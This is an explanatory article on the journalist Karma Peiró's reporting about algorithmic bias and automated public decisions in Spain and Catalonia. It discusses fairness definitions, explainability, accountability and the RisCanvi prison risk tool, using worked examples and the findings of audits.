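# Karma Peiró's journalism on algorithmic bias and AI ethics

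## Who Karma Peiró is and what her articles are about

Karma Peiró is a Barcelona-based journalist who has specialised in information and communication technologies since 1995. She writes in Catalan and Spanish. Her work on artificial intelligence (AI) is mostly about algorithms, the programmed rules software follows to carry out a task, and what happens when public bodies and companies use them to sort people. Her recurring subjects include the data such software learns from and facial recognition, which compares a face image with stored images to confirm or find an identity. She writes for general readers about practical ethical questions: whether a program treats some groups worse than others, whether anyone can explain its result to the person affected, and who has to correct mistakes.

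### Newsrooms, open data and a foundation

Peiró has worked for the Barcelona daily La Vanguardia and for the Catalan public broadcasters TV3 and Catalunya Ràdio, and she was executive editor of NacióDigital, a news site in Catalan. The short biography *Karma Peiró* lists these posts without dates and calls her a "journalist and data activist". She both campaigns for public administrations to open their data and reports on what they do with it.

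Her data journalism and her writing on AI developed together. *Peiró Karma*, an April 2020 profile in a directory of people who work on cities, describes her as an independent journalist and lists several investigations. For #Cuéntalo (2018), she worked with Catalan archivists, the journalist Cristina Fallarás and Barcelona's supercomputing centre, using AI to analyse 2.75 million tweets in which people told stories of male violence against women. A year later, she and the journalists Xaquín Veira and Rocío Minvielle used open data to examine male violence in Catalonia, with the stated aim of holding the authorities to account. Her prizes are largely for her data journalism. CTG UAlbany's *Karma Peiró* lists a Barcelona city award for an investigation into violence against minors and a 2020 award from the Association of Women Journalists of Catalonia. It also lists a 2019 Catalan government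 prize for explaining technology to the public.

Peiró co-founded the Visualization for Transparency Foundation (ViT) with Veira, a former graphics journalist at the New York Times and the Guardian. ViT promotes open data so that citizens can hold public bodies to account. According to its own entry on the Spanish government's open data portal, datos.gob.es (2025), it was founded in 2020 and is based in Girona. It files requests for public information and publishes the data it obtains for others to reuse. ViT is a non-profit but charges for its work, and its clients include the United Nations Environment Programme, National Geographic and a Canadian health information institute.

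Her current posts are harder to establish because most of her biographies are undated. The fullest list comes from CTG UAlbany, a centre for technology in government at the University at Albany in New York State. It lists her as ViT's executive director and a doctoral candidate at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona. She also co-directs ViT's master's degree in visual tools, where she teaches ethics, and teaches at the University of Girona and the Blanquerna communication school. She sits on the advisory council of Catalonia's observatory for AI ethics and on the ethics committee of the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya. The Government of Catalonia's *Karma Peiró* adds an advisory role on digital justice at the charity Oxfam Intermón and membership of Algorights, a network for human rights in AI.

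*Com s'informa sobre Intel·ligència Artificial?* (Aguiló and Zalduendo, 2023), a study of how the press covers AI, listed Peiró as co-founder and director of the ViT foundation in February 2023. Her author page at Barcelona Metròpolis, the city's magazine, was last updated in October 2022 and lists her as coordinator of technology communities at Barcelona City Council. The page does not mention ViT, so the text may well be older than its date. Peiró has advised, taught and worked for the kind of institution she writes about, which gives her access that few reporters have and also makes her a participant in the debate.

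### Where the texts appeared

Her work on AI and data appears in magazines, reports by public bodies and campaign groups, and audio. She wrote some pieces alone, co-wrote several articles on biased data with the computer scientist Ricardo Baeza-Yates, and contributed a chapter or answered questions for others. The 2020 profile credits her with the chapter on Spain in a European survey of automated decisions by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. It also credits her with the research chapter of the Autoritat Catalana de Protecció de Dades' *Intel·ligència Artificial* (2020), a report by Catalonia's data protection regulator. CCCB Lab's *Karma Peiró*, an author page at the online magazine of Barcelona's centre for contemporary culture, lists an essay on journalism and big data. Fundació .cat's *La trucada, with Karma Peiró* recommends a podcast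 in which the journalist Joao França interviews her about automated decisions.

| Text | Where | Date | Peiró's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Spain", in *Automating Society* | AlgorithmWatch and Bertelsmann Stiftung | 2018, according to her profile | Chapter in a report by others |
| *Intel·ligència Artificial. Decisions Automatitzades a Catalunya* | Autoritat Catalana de Protecció de Dades | January 2020 | Research for chapter 2 |
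| "Smart, sustainable and ethical cities" | Barcelona Metròpolis | On her author page by October 2022 | Article under her name |
| "The Cambrian Age of Journalism" | CCCB Lab | Undated | Article under her name, on data |
| *La Trucada* | Joao França's podcast | Undated | Interview with her |

She also co-produces a podcast of her own on journalism and digital communication, *Ladridos al amo*, with the science journalist Luis Ángel Fernández Hermana.

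### A refused benefit

An example is the easiest way to learn the vocabulary of this debate. Suppose a woman applies to her regional government for a social benefit. A program compares her details with those of earlier applicants and gives her a low score, and she then receives a letter of refusal.

She will want to know whether the program or a person made the decision. The program is an automated decision algorithm (ADA in the Catalan report of 2020), which uses data to make or propose a decision about a person. If the score triggered the letter by itself, the program made the decision. If a caseworker looked at the score and signed the refusal, the office was using the program for decision support, meaning that its output served as advice and a person formally made the decision. The letter can be identical in both cases, but European law treats them differently.

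Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented to it. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

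Whether Article 22 applies therefore depends largely on the word "solely". It does not apply if a caseworker reads the file and sometimes overrules the score. But if the caseworker approves four hundred scores in an afternoon, the review is a formality, and lawyers can argue about whether a human decided anything. Even a fully automatic refusal may be lawful if a statute authorises the benefits office to make it.

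A machine-learning program derives its rules from past examples, called training data. If caseworkers in earlier years turned down applicants from one district more often than their circumstances justified, the program will repeat that pattern. It can do so without data on anyone's origin, because a postcode can stand in for it. The result is algorithmic bias, a systematic error that puts some people or groups at a disadvantage. Wrongly refusing single mothers twice as often as other applicants is bias, unlike an isolated mistake such as misreading one income statement.

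*Tecnologia excloent* (2017), an article by Nereida Carrillo, not Peiró, gave this explanation in the Catalan newspaper Ara as early as October 2017. Sara Hajian, a data analyst at the technology centre Eurecat, told Carrillo that the discrimination is unintended and often starts in data that reflect historical discrimination. Josep Domingo Ferrer, who holds a UNESCO chair in data privacy, proposed cleaning the training data so that programs do not learn rules based on sensitive attributes. One of Carrillo's examples fits the argument poorly. She cited a Harvard study in which Airbnb guests with African American names were less likely to be accepted, but it was the hosts who rejected them, so correcting an algorithm would not remove the prejudice.

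The applicant is also owed reasons for the algorithm's result. Explainability is the possibility of giving affected people reasons they can understand. Telling her only that she scored 41 and the threshold is 50 would be accurate but useless. She needs a reason she can check and dispute, such as that the program counted a former flatmate's income as hers. Publishing the source code would not necessarily reveal such a reason, and private owners often refuse to publish it. Carrillo reported that banks regard the workings of their credit algorithms as a trade secret.

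Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to answer for a decision and correct it. In the benefit case, that could be the caseworker, the office, the ministry that bought the program or the company that wrote it, and each can blame another. An audit, which examines a system's data, errors and effects, helps establish who is responsible. Ideally, the auditor is independent of the system's owner. Without an audit, the burden of proof falls on the applicant. The lawyer Pere Vidal told Carrillo that a complainant needs an expert computing report to show that an algorithm uses forbidden criteria, and that such evidence is hard to produce. Domingo proposed letting a public authority inspect algorithms on citizens' behalf, so that companies could still keep their secrets from competitors.

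Carrillo also wrote that the GDPR, then seven months from taking effect, specifically prohibited discrimination in automated decisions. This overstates the law. Article 22 mainly covers decisions made without human involvement. It restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnic origin or religion but contains no general rule against biased results, so a woman refused because of her postcode would also have to rely on equality law.

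### What the press around her was reporting

The sociologist Bru Aguiló and the journalist and historian Paul Zalduendo tried to measure how often newspapers asked such questions. Their study was for Lafede.cat, a federation of Catalan global justice organisations, and the media observatory Mèdia.cat, and it covered seven outlets present in Catalonia: Ara, La Vanguardia, El Periódico, El País, El Mundo, elDiario.es and the Catalan public broadcasting corporation, CCMA. A press-monitoring company searched the digital editions from 1 January to 30 June 2022 for "artificial intelligence", its abbreviation and "algorithm" in Catalan and Spanish. It found 253 items, including opinion pieces, agency copy and sponsored content. Aguiló and Zalduendo recorded each item's section, topic, economic sector, sources and general approach.

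They classed 185 items, or 73.1%, as "technosolutionist", meaning that the piece described only AI's benefits. The other 68 took what the study calls a broad or rights-based approach. A piece could enter that second category by discussing a technical limit of the software without mentioning anyone's rights, so the share of journalism about rights was probably lower than 26.9%. Algorithmic bias came up in 27 items, lack of regulation in 25 and lack of algorithmic transparency in only 10.

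About a third of the items (32.8%) were about the design, production or launch of a commercial product, compared with 24.9% on public policy and 11.9% on civil society initiatives. Only 11 items, fewer than two a month across seven outlets, dealt with AI in public administration, the setting of the refused benefit.

Companies were also the most frequent sources, with 193 of the 636 that Aguiló and Zalduendo counted. They appeared in 106 items, 55 of which cited nobody else. Civil society organisations appeared in 44 items. Reporters who quoted academics tended to quote more than one, while those covering a government programme often relied on a single official source, the institution running it. Aguiló and Zalduendo add that some research centres quoted as independent were partners in the industrial groupings that develop the technology, though their method could not measure how often this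 happened.

La Vanguardia supplied 107 items and Ara only three, so the totals depend heavily on one newspaper. NacióDigital, where Peiró had been an editor, was not in the sample. The period ended five months before the release of ChatGPT, which changed both the amount and the subject of AI news. Lafede.cat also campaigns on the issue, and deciding whether an article is one-sided takes judgement. Still, the gap of 185 to 68 is wide enough that it would remain even if many classifications were disputed.

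The main gap the study found was responsibility. It recommends that reporters find out who developed and installed a system, who paid for it, which law applies, who will audit it, who is liable when it fails and where people harmed by it can turn. It also recommends that they include people from the groups most exposed to errors for their knowledge of the subject, not only for their stories as victims.

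Aguiló and Zalduendo, who produced the figures and the classification, interviewed Peiró and six other specialists after the count to help turn the results into recommendations. All seven attributed the weaknesses in coverage partly to newsrooms handing work to freelancers, having few reporters with technical knowledge and allowing little time for a subject that needs a lot of it. Technology companies, meanwhile, have large communications departments. One of the journalists described receiving a very large number of messages offering sources and contacts inside the industry.

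## First articles on biased data, and those signed with Ricardo Baeza-Yates

Journalists can work around the shortage of technical knowledge in newsrooms by writing with a specialist, as Peiró did with Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a Chilean computer scientist who works on web search. He had spent much of his career building the kind of software whose faults he was now explaining. His *Detailed Curriculum Vitae* lists a post as a head of research at Yahoo from 2006 to 2016, four years as chief technology officer of the search company NTENT and a part-time chair at Pompeu Fabra University. He also sat on the Spanish government's AI advisory council from July 2020 to March 2023.

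The CCCB, Barcelona's centre for contemporary culture, lists an item by Peiró and Baeza-Yates in its digital archive but gives no title. It is probably CCCB Lab's *Can AI create a more just world?*, which appeared in the centre's online magazine by March 2021. Because the match is not certain, it is safer to credit the arguments to the article than to either of them.

### Why let a biased program decide?

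The article opens with the British school-leavers who protested in the streets in August 2020. They had missed classes because of the pandemic, so teachers estimated each pupil's grade and ranked pupils against their classmates. Ofqual, the exams regulator, then ran an algorithm that also took account of each school's results over the previous three years, to make the 2020 results follow the usual pattern. The algorithm lowered the teacher's grade in 40% of cases, and strong pupils at schools with a poor record lost university places.

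Even if all the school results had been accurate, the outcome would still have been unfair, because Ofqual had chosen to let a school's past results count against a pupil who had no part in them. The bias came from the design, so cleaning the data would not have removed it.

The CCCB Lab article then asks why anyone lets algorithms make decisions if they are known to be biased. One possible answer is that the benefits outweigh the errors, but the article questions whether that is fair to the pupils who lost out. It is a good question, because the benefits and the errors fall on different people, and more accurate national results do not help someone whose own grade is wrong.

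The article also argues that not every bias is harmful. Its best example comes from the University of Chile, where women made up about 20% of the students in an engineering faculty. From 2014 the university reserved 5% of the faculty's places for women, and later 8%. Within five years their share had passed 30%. Even the larger quota can explain only about eight points of that rise. The CCCB Lab article attributes the rest to more women applying because they thought they had a better chance and would have more female classmates. That is plausible, but it is hard to rule out other causes without a comparable faculty that had no quota.

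Another example is much weaker. CCCB Lab suggests that women's greater empathy with patients would justify their majority in nursing. Even if the average difference were real, it wouldn't show how empathetic a particular male applicant is. A hiring program that marked him down because of that average would be doing what the rest of the article warns against.

The article ends with three principles: awareness of bias, fairness and transparency. If a system is not transparent enough, it must at least be open to audit. The first principle requires the algorithm to be "fully aware of what it is doing". No algorithm of this kind can be, so the duty makes sense only if it falls on the people who build and run the system.

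CCCB Lab cites the Oxford researcher Sandra Wachter, who proposes a right to "counterfactual explanations". A person refused a mortgage could ask the bank whether an extra 10,000 euros a year would have changed the result. The applicant would learn what to change or dispute, and the bank would not have to publish its code. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh objects that such explanations can be biased too. For instance, a bank could mention income but leave out the postcode, even though changing either would have reversed the refusal.

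The last proposal is a virtual assistant, modelled on Jiminy Cricket, that would warn people when they speak or act out of prejudice. CCCB Lab calls this a partial solution, with the drawback that the device would listen to everything its owner says.

### How results become new data

Bias can enter through the data, the design of the algorithm or the way people use the system. Baeza-Yates specialises in the third. In *El diseño de algoritmos tiene una carga ética enorme* (Luna, 2018), an interview with the Spanish science news agency SINC, he discusses recommendation software like Amazon's. A customer shown three options will pick only from those three. The software records the choice as a preference and uses it for the next recommendation, so the algorithm and the customer's opinion shape each other.

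This can enlarge a bias. Suppose a company has hired 900 men and 100 women. It deletes the gender column from their records, then uses them to train a program that scores applicants by their resemblance to past hires. In each later hiring round, equal numbers of equally qualified men and women apply, and the company hires the 1,000 with the highest scores. Without bias, about 500 of them would be women.

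Deleting the gender column does not hide gender, because a career break can reveal it, just as a postcode can reveal origin. Since only the closest matches get jobs, the majority's advantage can grow at the top of the list. If women's share of new hires is four-fifths of their share in the training data, and the company retrains the program after each round on the latest hires alone, women's share of hires falls by a fifth each round.

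| Invented example | Men | Women | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past hires | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Round one | 920 | 80 | 8% |
| Round two | 936 | 64 | 6.4% |

Over the two rounds, women get 144 jobs instead of about 1,000, a loss of 856. Copying the old 10% rate accounts for 800 of the lost jobs, since that alone would have given women 200. The other 56 are lost because feedback increases the bias. The feedback matters more the longer it runs. At the same rate of decline, women would get about 11 of the 1,000 jobs in round ten. If the company kept its older records in the training data, the decline would be slower, with 72 women hired in round two instead of 64.

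All three routes are present here. The unbalanced records are a bias in the data. Scoring people by their resemblance to past hires, when the company could have used job performance, is a bias of design. Retraining is the third route, because it turns the company's decisions into evidence for the next ones.

The company might never notice, because it can check how well its new employees perform but not how the rejected women would have done. Lenders have the same problem, since they see only whether the applicants they accept repay. Baeza-Yates still works on these problems. KTH, the Stockholm university where he is now a part-time professor, lists a 2025 conference paper on mitigating data bias and another from 2026 on "reject inference" in credit scoring, the practice of estimating how refused applicants would have behaved (*Publications by Ricardo Alberto Baeza-Yates*). In the law journal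 InDret, Cervera and Obiol Anaya (2025) list this mechanism, the negative feedback loop, as one of five forms of algorithmic discrimination, alongside biased correlations and the use of proxies.

In *Bias on the Web*, the summary of a talk at Barcelona's supercomputing centre, Baeza-Yates (2020) recommends removing bias from data, considering context and using a technique called "explore and exploit". A website using this technique shows some users items that its ranking would have left out, to find out whether people like them. The company in the example could similarly fill 50 of its 1,000 jobs by lottery among qualified applicants. About 25 would go to women, and the company would begin to learn what its program had been missing.

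Correcting only the data would do less. If the company counted each woman's record nine times, men and women would carry equal weight. But all 100 women had got through the old selection, and copying their records adds no information about anyone else.

### Removing bias in theory and in practice

Baeza-Yates told Luna in 2018 that a designer who is conscious of their own biases can make an algorithm fair by building in a balance. He added that many programmers are unaware of the ethical significance of their work. By September 2021 he was putting more emphasis on the obstacles. La Marea's *Hasta qué punto necesitamos o queremos usar algoritmos para cambiar el mundo* (2021) reports on a seminar on algorithmic justice and gender at Spain's Instituto de las Mujeres, where he said that algorithms without bias are possible in theory but that many things prevent them in practice: there is not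 enough data, some things are unknown and others need more study.

In the recruitment example, the company can test for bias against women because it knows which employees are women. It cannot easily run the same test for people who care for a sick relative or grew up in a poor district if it has never recorded those facts. Recording them would mean holding more sensitive data about its staff.

Other speakers at the seminar doubted that better design would be enough. Sergi Yanes, a researcher at the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya, said that unwanted biases result from an unequal society. Lorena Jaume-Palasí, a co-founder of AlgorithmWatch, compared an algorithm to a motorway, which needs maintenance after it opens. People change their behaviour once they know that a program is judging them, and new biases can appear that no designer could have found beforehand. This does not contradict Baeza-Yates,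 but it means that correcting bias is continuing work that needs funding.

In *Recomendaciones para una IA responsable*, Baeza-Yates objects to the term "trustworthy AI" because AI systems are not always reliable and because the term shifts the problem from their creators to their users.

### People are prejudiced too

If an office stops using a biased program, a person has to make the decision instead, and people have prejudices that are hard to detect and harder to change. Baeza-Yates argued similarly at the seminar that human decisions suffer from both bias and "noise", meaning that people decide similar cases differently depending on their mood or how they slept. He said noise is sometimes worse than bias.

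A second CCCB Lab article, on human and machine decisions, explains the difference between bias and noise with an image from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Darts that all land to the left of the target show bias, and darts scattered all over it show noise. The article gives an example from the US asylum system, where an applicant's chances depended heavily on the judge, with one approving 5% of claims and another 88%.

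Its main evidence is a study of bail decisions in New York by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. They trained a program on past cases and compared its predictions with the judges' decisions. According to CCCB Lab, the program could have cut crime by 25% with the same number of people on bail, or released 42% of the defendants whom judges had kept in jail, with no increase in crime. But it was also slightly more biased than the most racist judge. Age was the only demographic fact it used, but criminal records carried the information about race.

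These figures are a serious argument for using such programs, but they are estimates, not experimental results. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done on bail, just as nobody knows how the rejected women would have performed in the job. A less noisy program is also not necessarily fairer, since one that rejected every woman would have no noise. A program can repeat the same error in every court that uses it, while a judge's prejudice affects the cases in one courtroom.

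The second article quotes Jaume-Palasí's reply that judges have to consider the context of each case, and that the law may require them to release someone they expect to reoffend. A program that only predicts reoffending therefore doesn't cover everything the court has to decide.

At the seminar, the programmer Margarita Padilla spoke about scores that come without reasons. Her doctor had prescribed pills for cholesterol because of "risk factors" but could not tell her which ones, because the machine did not show them. She said that a judge in a rape case who mentions the victim's miniskirt at least states a reason that others can challenge.

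A biased program is easier to correct than a biased official, but only if somebody independent can test it. An auditor can change a single detail in a file, run the program again and see whether the result changes, which nobody can do with a judge. This requires access to the program, and the Spanish government, for example, would not release the code of the one that vets applications for its electricity subsidy.

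The argument from noise also applies only to programs that return the same score whenever they receive the same file. Chatbots and other systems built on large language models can be noisy as well as biased, because they usually choose their words partly at random. A recruiter who submits the same CV twice may get two different assessments.

### When two definitions of fairness conflict

CCCB Lab's first article acknowledges that people often know in which direction to correct a bias but not how far. Reasonable definitions of fairness can also be incompatible. The best-known case is COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk that a US defendant will reoffend. CCCB Lab writes that it always gave black and Hispanic defendants a higher probability than white ones. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica reported a narrower finding, that among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were almost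 twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled higher-risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same risk of reoffending for both groups.

Both can be right. In another invented example, 500 of the 1,000 people in group A will reoffend, and 200 of the 1,000 in group B will. In each group, a program flags 80% of the future reoffenders, and 80% of the people it flags will reoffend.

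| Invented example | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Share of these wrongly flagged | 20% | 5% |

Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, but someone who would not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in group A. The program's owner could reduce these false alarms by flagging fewer people in group A, but would then miss more of that group's reoffenders. As long as the groups reoffend at different rates and the program makes mistakes, no adjustment can make all three measures equal across the groups.

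Newer techniques do not remove the conflict. Telos, Fundación Telefónica's magazine, describes "multicalibration", a method for making an algorithm highly accurate in many subgroups of a population. This helps small groups when an overall average hides the algorithm's errors about them. But the program in the table is equally reliable for both groups by one measure and still produces more false alarms for one group than for the other.

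"Unbiased" therefore has no single meaning, but some complaints of bias are more than a matter of taste. The recruitment program turns away women who are as well qualified as the men it selects, which is hard to defend under any of these definitions. The definitions conflict when the groups differ in the outcome that the program predicts, and even then the recorded difference may be partly false. Police and courts record arrests and convictions, so a heavily policed district will appear to have more reoffenders than a lightly policed one with the same amount of crime.

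Where a real difference remains, someone has to decide whether it is worse to jail a person who would have done no harm or to release one who will do harm. An engineer who sets the program's threshold makes that choice, whether or not a court or parliament has discussed it.

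## 2019 and 2020: reporting on automated decisions in Spain and Catalonia

Peiró also reported on particular programs and the offices that used them. Peiró wrote the chapter *Spain* in AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society* (2019). *Peiró Karma* dates the chapter to 2018, but the imprint dates the first edition to January 2019. The journalist Jose Miguel Calatayud wrote the Spanish chapter in the 2020 edition.

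Peiró wrote that all uses of automated decisions in Spain were at a very experimental stage, and that many of her examples had only been announced. This doesn't fit some of her own entries, such as the one on the public employment service, which was already using an automated system to calculate unemployment benefits. She noted that the number of people on long-term benefits had fallen by more than half in eight years, but said it was unclear how much the system had contributed. The service's programs were incompatible, so a mistake in a single field could change a payment.

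Another entry is about VeriPol, a police program that estimates whether a robbery complaint is false. She reports the police's figures of 91% accuracy, 9.7% false positives and 7.3% false negatives, but does not work out what they mean for victims. Suppose 100 of 1,000 complaints are false, and that VeriPol wrongly flags 9.7% of the honest complaints and misses 7.3% of the false ones. It would then flag about 93 false complaints and 87 honest ones, so almost half of the people under suspicion would be telling the truth.

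### Fifty examples for the data protection regulator

A year later, Peiró published a much longer study as chapter 2 of the January 2020 report by the Autoritat Catalana de Protecció de Dades. Others wrote chapters 1, 3 and 4, on data protection and recommendations. About thirty researchers, entrepreneurs and other professionals helped her without pay. She collected more than fifty examples in ten fields: health, justice, education, banking, commerce, social services, work, cybersecurity, communication and computer vision. She presents them as a sample, and many were still research projects or pilots.

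The report deliberately leaves out technical detail to make the technology easier to understand, as the regulator's director, M. Àngels Barbarà, explains in the preamble. As a result, readers learn that a program uses 43 variables but not how much each one counts. They have to trust the person describing the program, who is often its creator or owner.

| Case | Data | Output | Who decides | Risk named in the chapter |
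|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital readmission | Basic information on thousands of past cases | Risk that a patient will return within 30 days | The hospital | None for this program; for health in general, a cancer that the algorithm misses and the doctor does not treat |
| RisCanvi, in prisons | 43 variables about the prisoner | Level of risk of reoffending | Prison staff, with a Treatment Board that confirms or changes the level | Bias of the kind reported in COMPAS, though she writes that no research had found it in Catalonia |
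| Barcelona's social services | 300,000 past interviews | Suggested aid or services | The social worker | Discrimination by family origin, gender or age |

Hospitals have a financial reason to avoid early readmissions. Ricard Gavaldà, a professor at the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya, told Peiró that the Catalan health service normally covers a hospital's full costs but pays only 40% if the patient returns within thirty days. A high score can justify keeping someone in bed for another two days, while a low one frees the bed and the hospital checks on the patient at home. Gavaldà says this saves public money and is good for patients. The two aims can diverge, however, because the hospital loses no payment if a patient returns on day 31, even though that patient may be just as ill.

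In the Barcelona case, social workers code each interview by the person's request, the problem and the help offered. The program learned from these codes and notes to suggest help for new applicants. Lluís Torrens, the city's director of social innovation, told Peiró that its suggestions were more accurate than the professionals' because they were less scattered. But Peiró reports that the city had never evaluated whether its social aid worked, so the interview records didn't show whether the help offered had been effective. A program that copied those past decisions could make more than 700 professionals more consistent, but nobody could know whether it made them more accurate.

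Torrens had commissioned an outside company to audit the program for bias. The program was running in three of the city's 40 centres at the time. Four years later, it was still listed in m4Social's *Radar de algoritmos* (2024), a register from Catalonia's non-profit sector.

### Who can explain a result, and who answers for it

Peiró's account of explainability is mainly about "black boxes", machine-learning programs that reach results in ways nobody can explain. She writes that people who suffer discrimination from one can ask how it reached its decision, but for now they will not get an answer. She expected researchers to solve this problem very soon.

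She also interviewed fourteen specialists on ethics, who disagree about how serious the problem is. Josep Domingo Ferrer says that technicians would have to reconstruct each disputed decision by hand, which is impossible on a large scale. Petia Radeva, who works on computer vision, calls black boxes a challenge rather than a problem, but adds that doctors cannot use algorithms they do not understand. The AI researcher Karina Gibert says that only part of AI is unexplainable. Programs that imitate human reasoning step by step can be explained, but they need too much computing power for complex problems.

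Ulises Cortés, of Barcelona's supercomputing centre, points out that customers never knew a banker's criteria either. This fairly answers anyone who thinks opacity began with computers, but it is less convincing as a defence of opacity, since a superior or a court could at least question the banker.

The interviews are more practical on accountability. Domingo describes how responsibility gets lost. A client has a vague idea of what the program should do, an analyst designs it, and a programmer writes it from imprecise instructions. The client and the analyst should check the result but rarely do. The philosopher Victòria Camps says responsibility lies with whoever commissions the program and decides its purpose. Gibert holds the designer responsible, unless the program keeps learning after its release, because nobody can then foresee everything it will do.

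Gibert proposes that an audit after a failure should establish whether the fault lay in the description of the problem, the design, the programming or a later deterioration. Different people would be responsible for each. This is the most useful suggestion in the chapter because it turns a general argument about blame into something an investigator can check, provided there are records of who decided what.

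Carlos Castillo, a computer scientist at Pompeu Fabra University, told Peiró that individuals have very few ways to find out that an algorithm discriminates against them, because the pattern appears only across many cases. He suggested that associations collect cases and file complaints under data protection law. Ramón López de Mántaras, an AI researcher, wanted the Catalan government to certify high-stakes algorithms, much as cars must pass a roadworthiness test.

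Peiró concludes that citizens should demand AI that is open to audit and to requests for explanation. This is in tension with the start of her chapter, where she writes that people will trust technology because history shows it has always moved humanity forward. In one of her examples, a London medical school's admissions program turned away about 60 applicants a year because they were women or had non-European surnames, until people looked at the results, distrusted them and stopped it.

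### Does the program decide?

On a visit to Barcelona, the American mathematician Cathy O'Neil asked Peiró whether she could decide if a child was about to suffer abuse at home. O'Neil said that machines were making that decision in the United States, although Peiró adds that the program never got beyond a pilot. Experts assured Peiró that in Catalonia, when someone's life is at stake, programs only support the decision, and a doctor, judge or teacher always makes the final one. When there are thousands of applicants, the program may make the decision without a person. Peiró gives the examples of job applications and social aid for which many people qualify equally.

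López de Mántaras told Peiró that recruiters look only at the CVs that have passed the algorithm's filter. The program alone therefore rejects some candidates, even when a person makes the final decision.

A second health example also makes the distinction harder to maintain. The University of Barcelona built a program that uses years of medical tests to detect injured workers who exaggerate their pain. Peiró writes that social security refuses sick leave when it detects exaggeration, which threatens the worker's income but not their life. She does not mention a doctor who reviews the program's result.

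Decision support is valuable only if the person can correct the program. López de Mántaras said that the best doctors misread 5% or 6% of mammograms and the algorithm 6% or 7%, but that together they were wrong in only 0.5% of cases. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong about the same image in 0.3% to 0.4% of cases, so reaching 0.5% would require them to settle nearly all their disagreements correctly. A doctor who always accepted the algorithm's answer would have its error rate of 6% or 7%, even if the hospital called the arrangement decision support.

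### How RisCanvi works

RisCanvi is a good test because Catalan prisons have used it since 2009 and people's freedom can depend on it. According to Naiara Bellio's 2021 AlgorithmWatch article *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, professionals interview prisoners every six months and enter their findings into a computer. The program estimates five risks: self-harm, violence inside prison, breaking the terms of a sentence (such as by not returning from leave), reoffending in general and violent reoffending. The results inform decisions on leave, transfers and parole.

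A short version with 10 factors gives a low or high rating for each risk. If any rating is high, staff move on to the full version, which has 43 factors and adds a medium rating. Violent offenders go straight to the full version.

Peiró's main source on RisCanvi was the psychologist Antonio Andrés Pueyo, who led the team that designed it. He told her that a mathematical system combined the 43 variables "to perfection". Her chapter describes RisCanvi as artificial intelligence and says it is updated every three years. *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit by the data company Dribia, corrects both statements. It lists only two revisions, in 2011 and 2017. For three of the five risks, RisCanvi still adds up points that experts chose in 2010, a method Dribia does not count as AI. Only the formulas for general reoffending and for breaking a sentence come from past data, and they date from 2017.

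The audit lists the short version's points for violence inside prison. Here they are applied to two invented prisoners who differ only in whether they have money.

| Factor | Points | Prisoner A | Prisoner B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already convicted | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| History of violence | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| Behaviour problems in prison | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| Drug or alcohol problems | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| Lack of money | +2 | 0 | +2 |
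| Total | | 3 | 5 |
| Rating (high from 5 points) | | Low | High |

A high rating here only leads to the longer assessment, but poverty alone has decided who undergoes it. Gemma Galdón, the founder of the audit organisation Eticas, warned in El Periódico (2021) that RisCanvi could contribute to socioeconomic discrimination by overestimating how dangerous prisoners from disadvantaged groups are. Lack of money may predict violence in prison, in which case removing this factor might make the estimate less accurate. Even so, prisoner B is being penalised for a circumstance that is hard to change in prison.

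The table also shows that RisCanvi's explainability problem differs from the one in Peiró's chapter. Anyone could explain prisoner B's rating in one sentence, but the code was not public and the software had no documentation. Dribia found that every query or change depended on one consultant at an outside supplier. For one risk, the software used a threshold of 0.97, while the document describing it gave 3.20. Gibert's method of tracing a fault would be hard to apply here because the records it needs were missing or wrong.

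### How often staff disagree with it

Andrés Pueyo told Peiró that the Treatment Board can keep, raise or lower the rating but must justify any change with evidence. Jordi Camps, a senior official in the Catalan justice department, similarly told AlgorithmWatch in 2021 that RisCanvi's result guided the decision without determining it. About 750 people worked with RisCanvi every day, and 100 of them were "validators" who confirmed or changed the rating. But Camps also said that the validators agreed with the algorithm in at least 95% of cases.

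An innocent explanation for that figure is that staff assess the risk factors themselves, so the rating already reflects much of their judgement, and they may agree with it because it is right. But staff also have reasons to accept a wrong rating. Accepting it takes no extra work, while changing it requires a written justification, and an official who lowers a rating may be held responsible if the prisoner reoffends.

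Peiró's chapter describes a program at a London medical school that matched the professors' assessments in 90% to 95% of cases. This convinced its designer that the program could replace the professors at that stage. But it had learned to copy their prejudices, so the high agreement was little evidence that its assessments were fair.

The prison administration could find out more from its own files. Dribia received records of about 175,000 short and full assessments from 2010 to 2021, so even if staff had changed only 5% of the ratings, there would be about 8,700 cases to study. If prisoners whose ratings staff lowered reoffended no more often than others with the same final rating, that would suggest staff were correcting real mistakes. A stronger test would be to give two groups of staff the same files, show only one group the program's rating, and compare their decisions.

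RisCanvi therefore formally only supports decisions, and the evidence does not establish how much it determines them in practice. Bellio reports that judges regard the administration, not the algorithm, as the decision-maker, which makes the program's result very hard for prisoners to appeal. The law professor Alejandro Huergo told her that the European rule on automated decisions has "a big hole" for such cases.

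### What the audits found

Peiró wrote in 2020 that no research had shown harmful bias in the Catalan tools, but there was little research that could have detected it. Castillo had studied the tools and thought they worked fairly well. But Camps acknowledged in 2021 that RisCanvi had never had an external audit, and that there were no statistics on its performance for women or foreigners.

Dribia found no serious discriminatory bias by sex, age or nationality in the full version. But the short version more often missed the risk of self-harm in women, foreigners and people under 30, who could therefore go without help. It also made more errors about foreigners when predicting reoffending. These results do not address Galdón's objection, which was about poverty.

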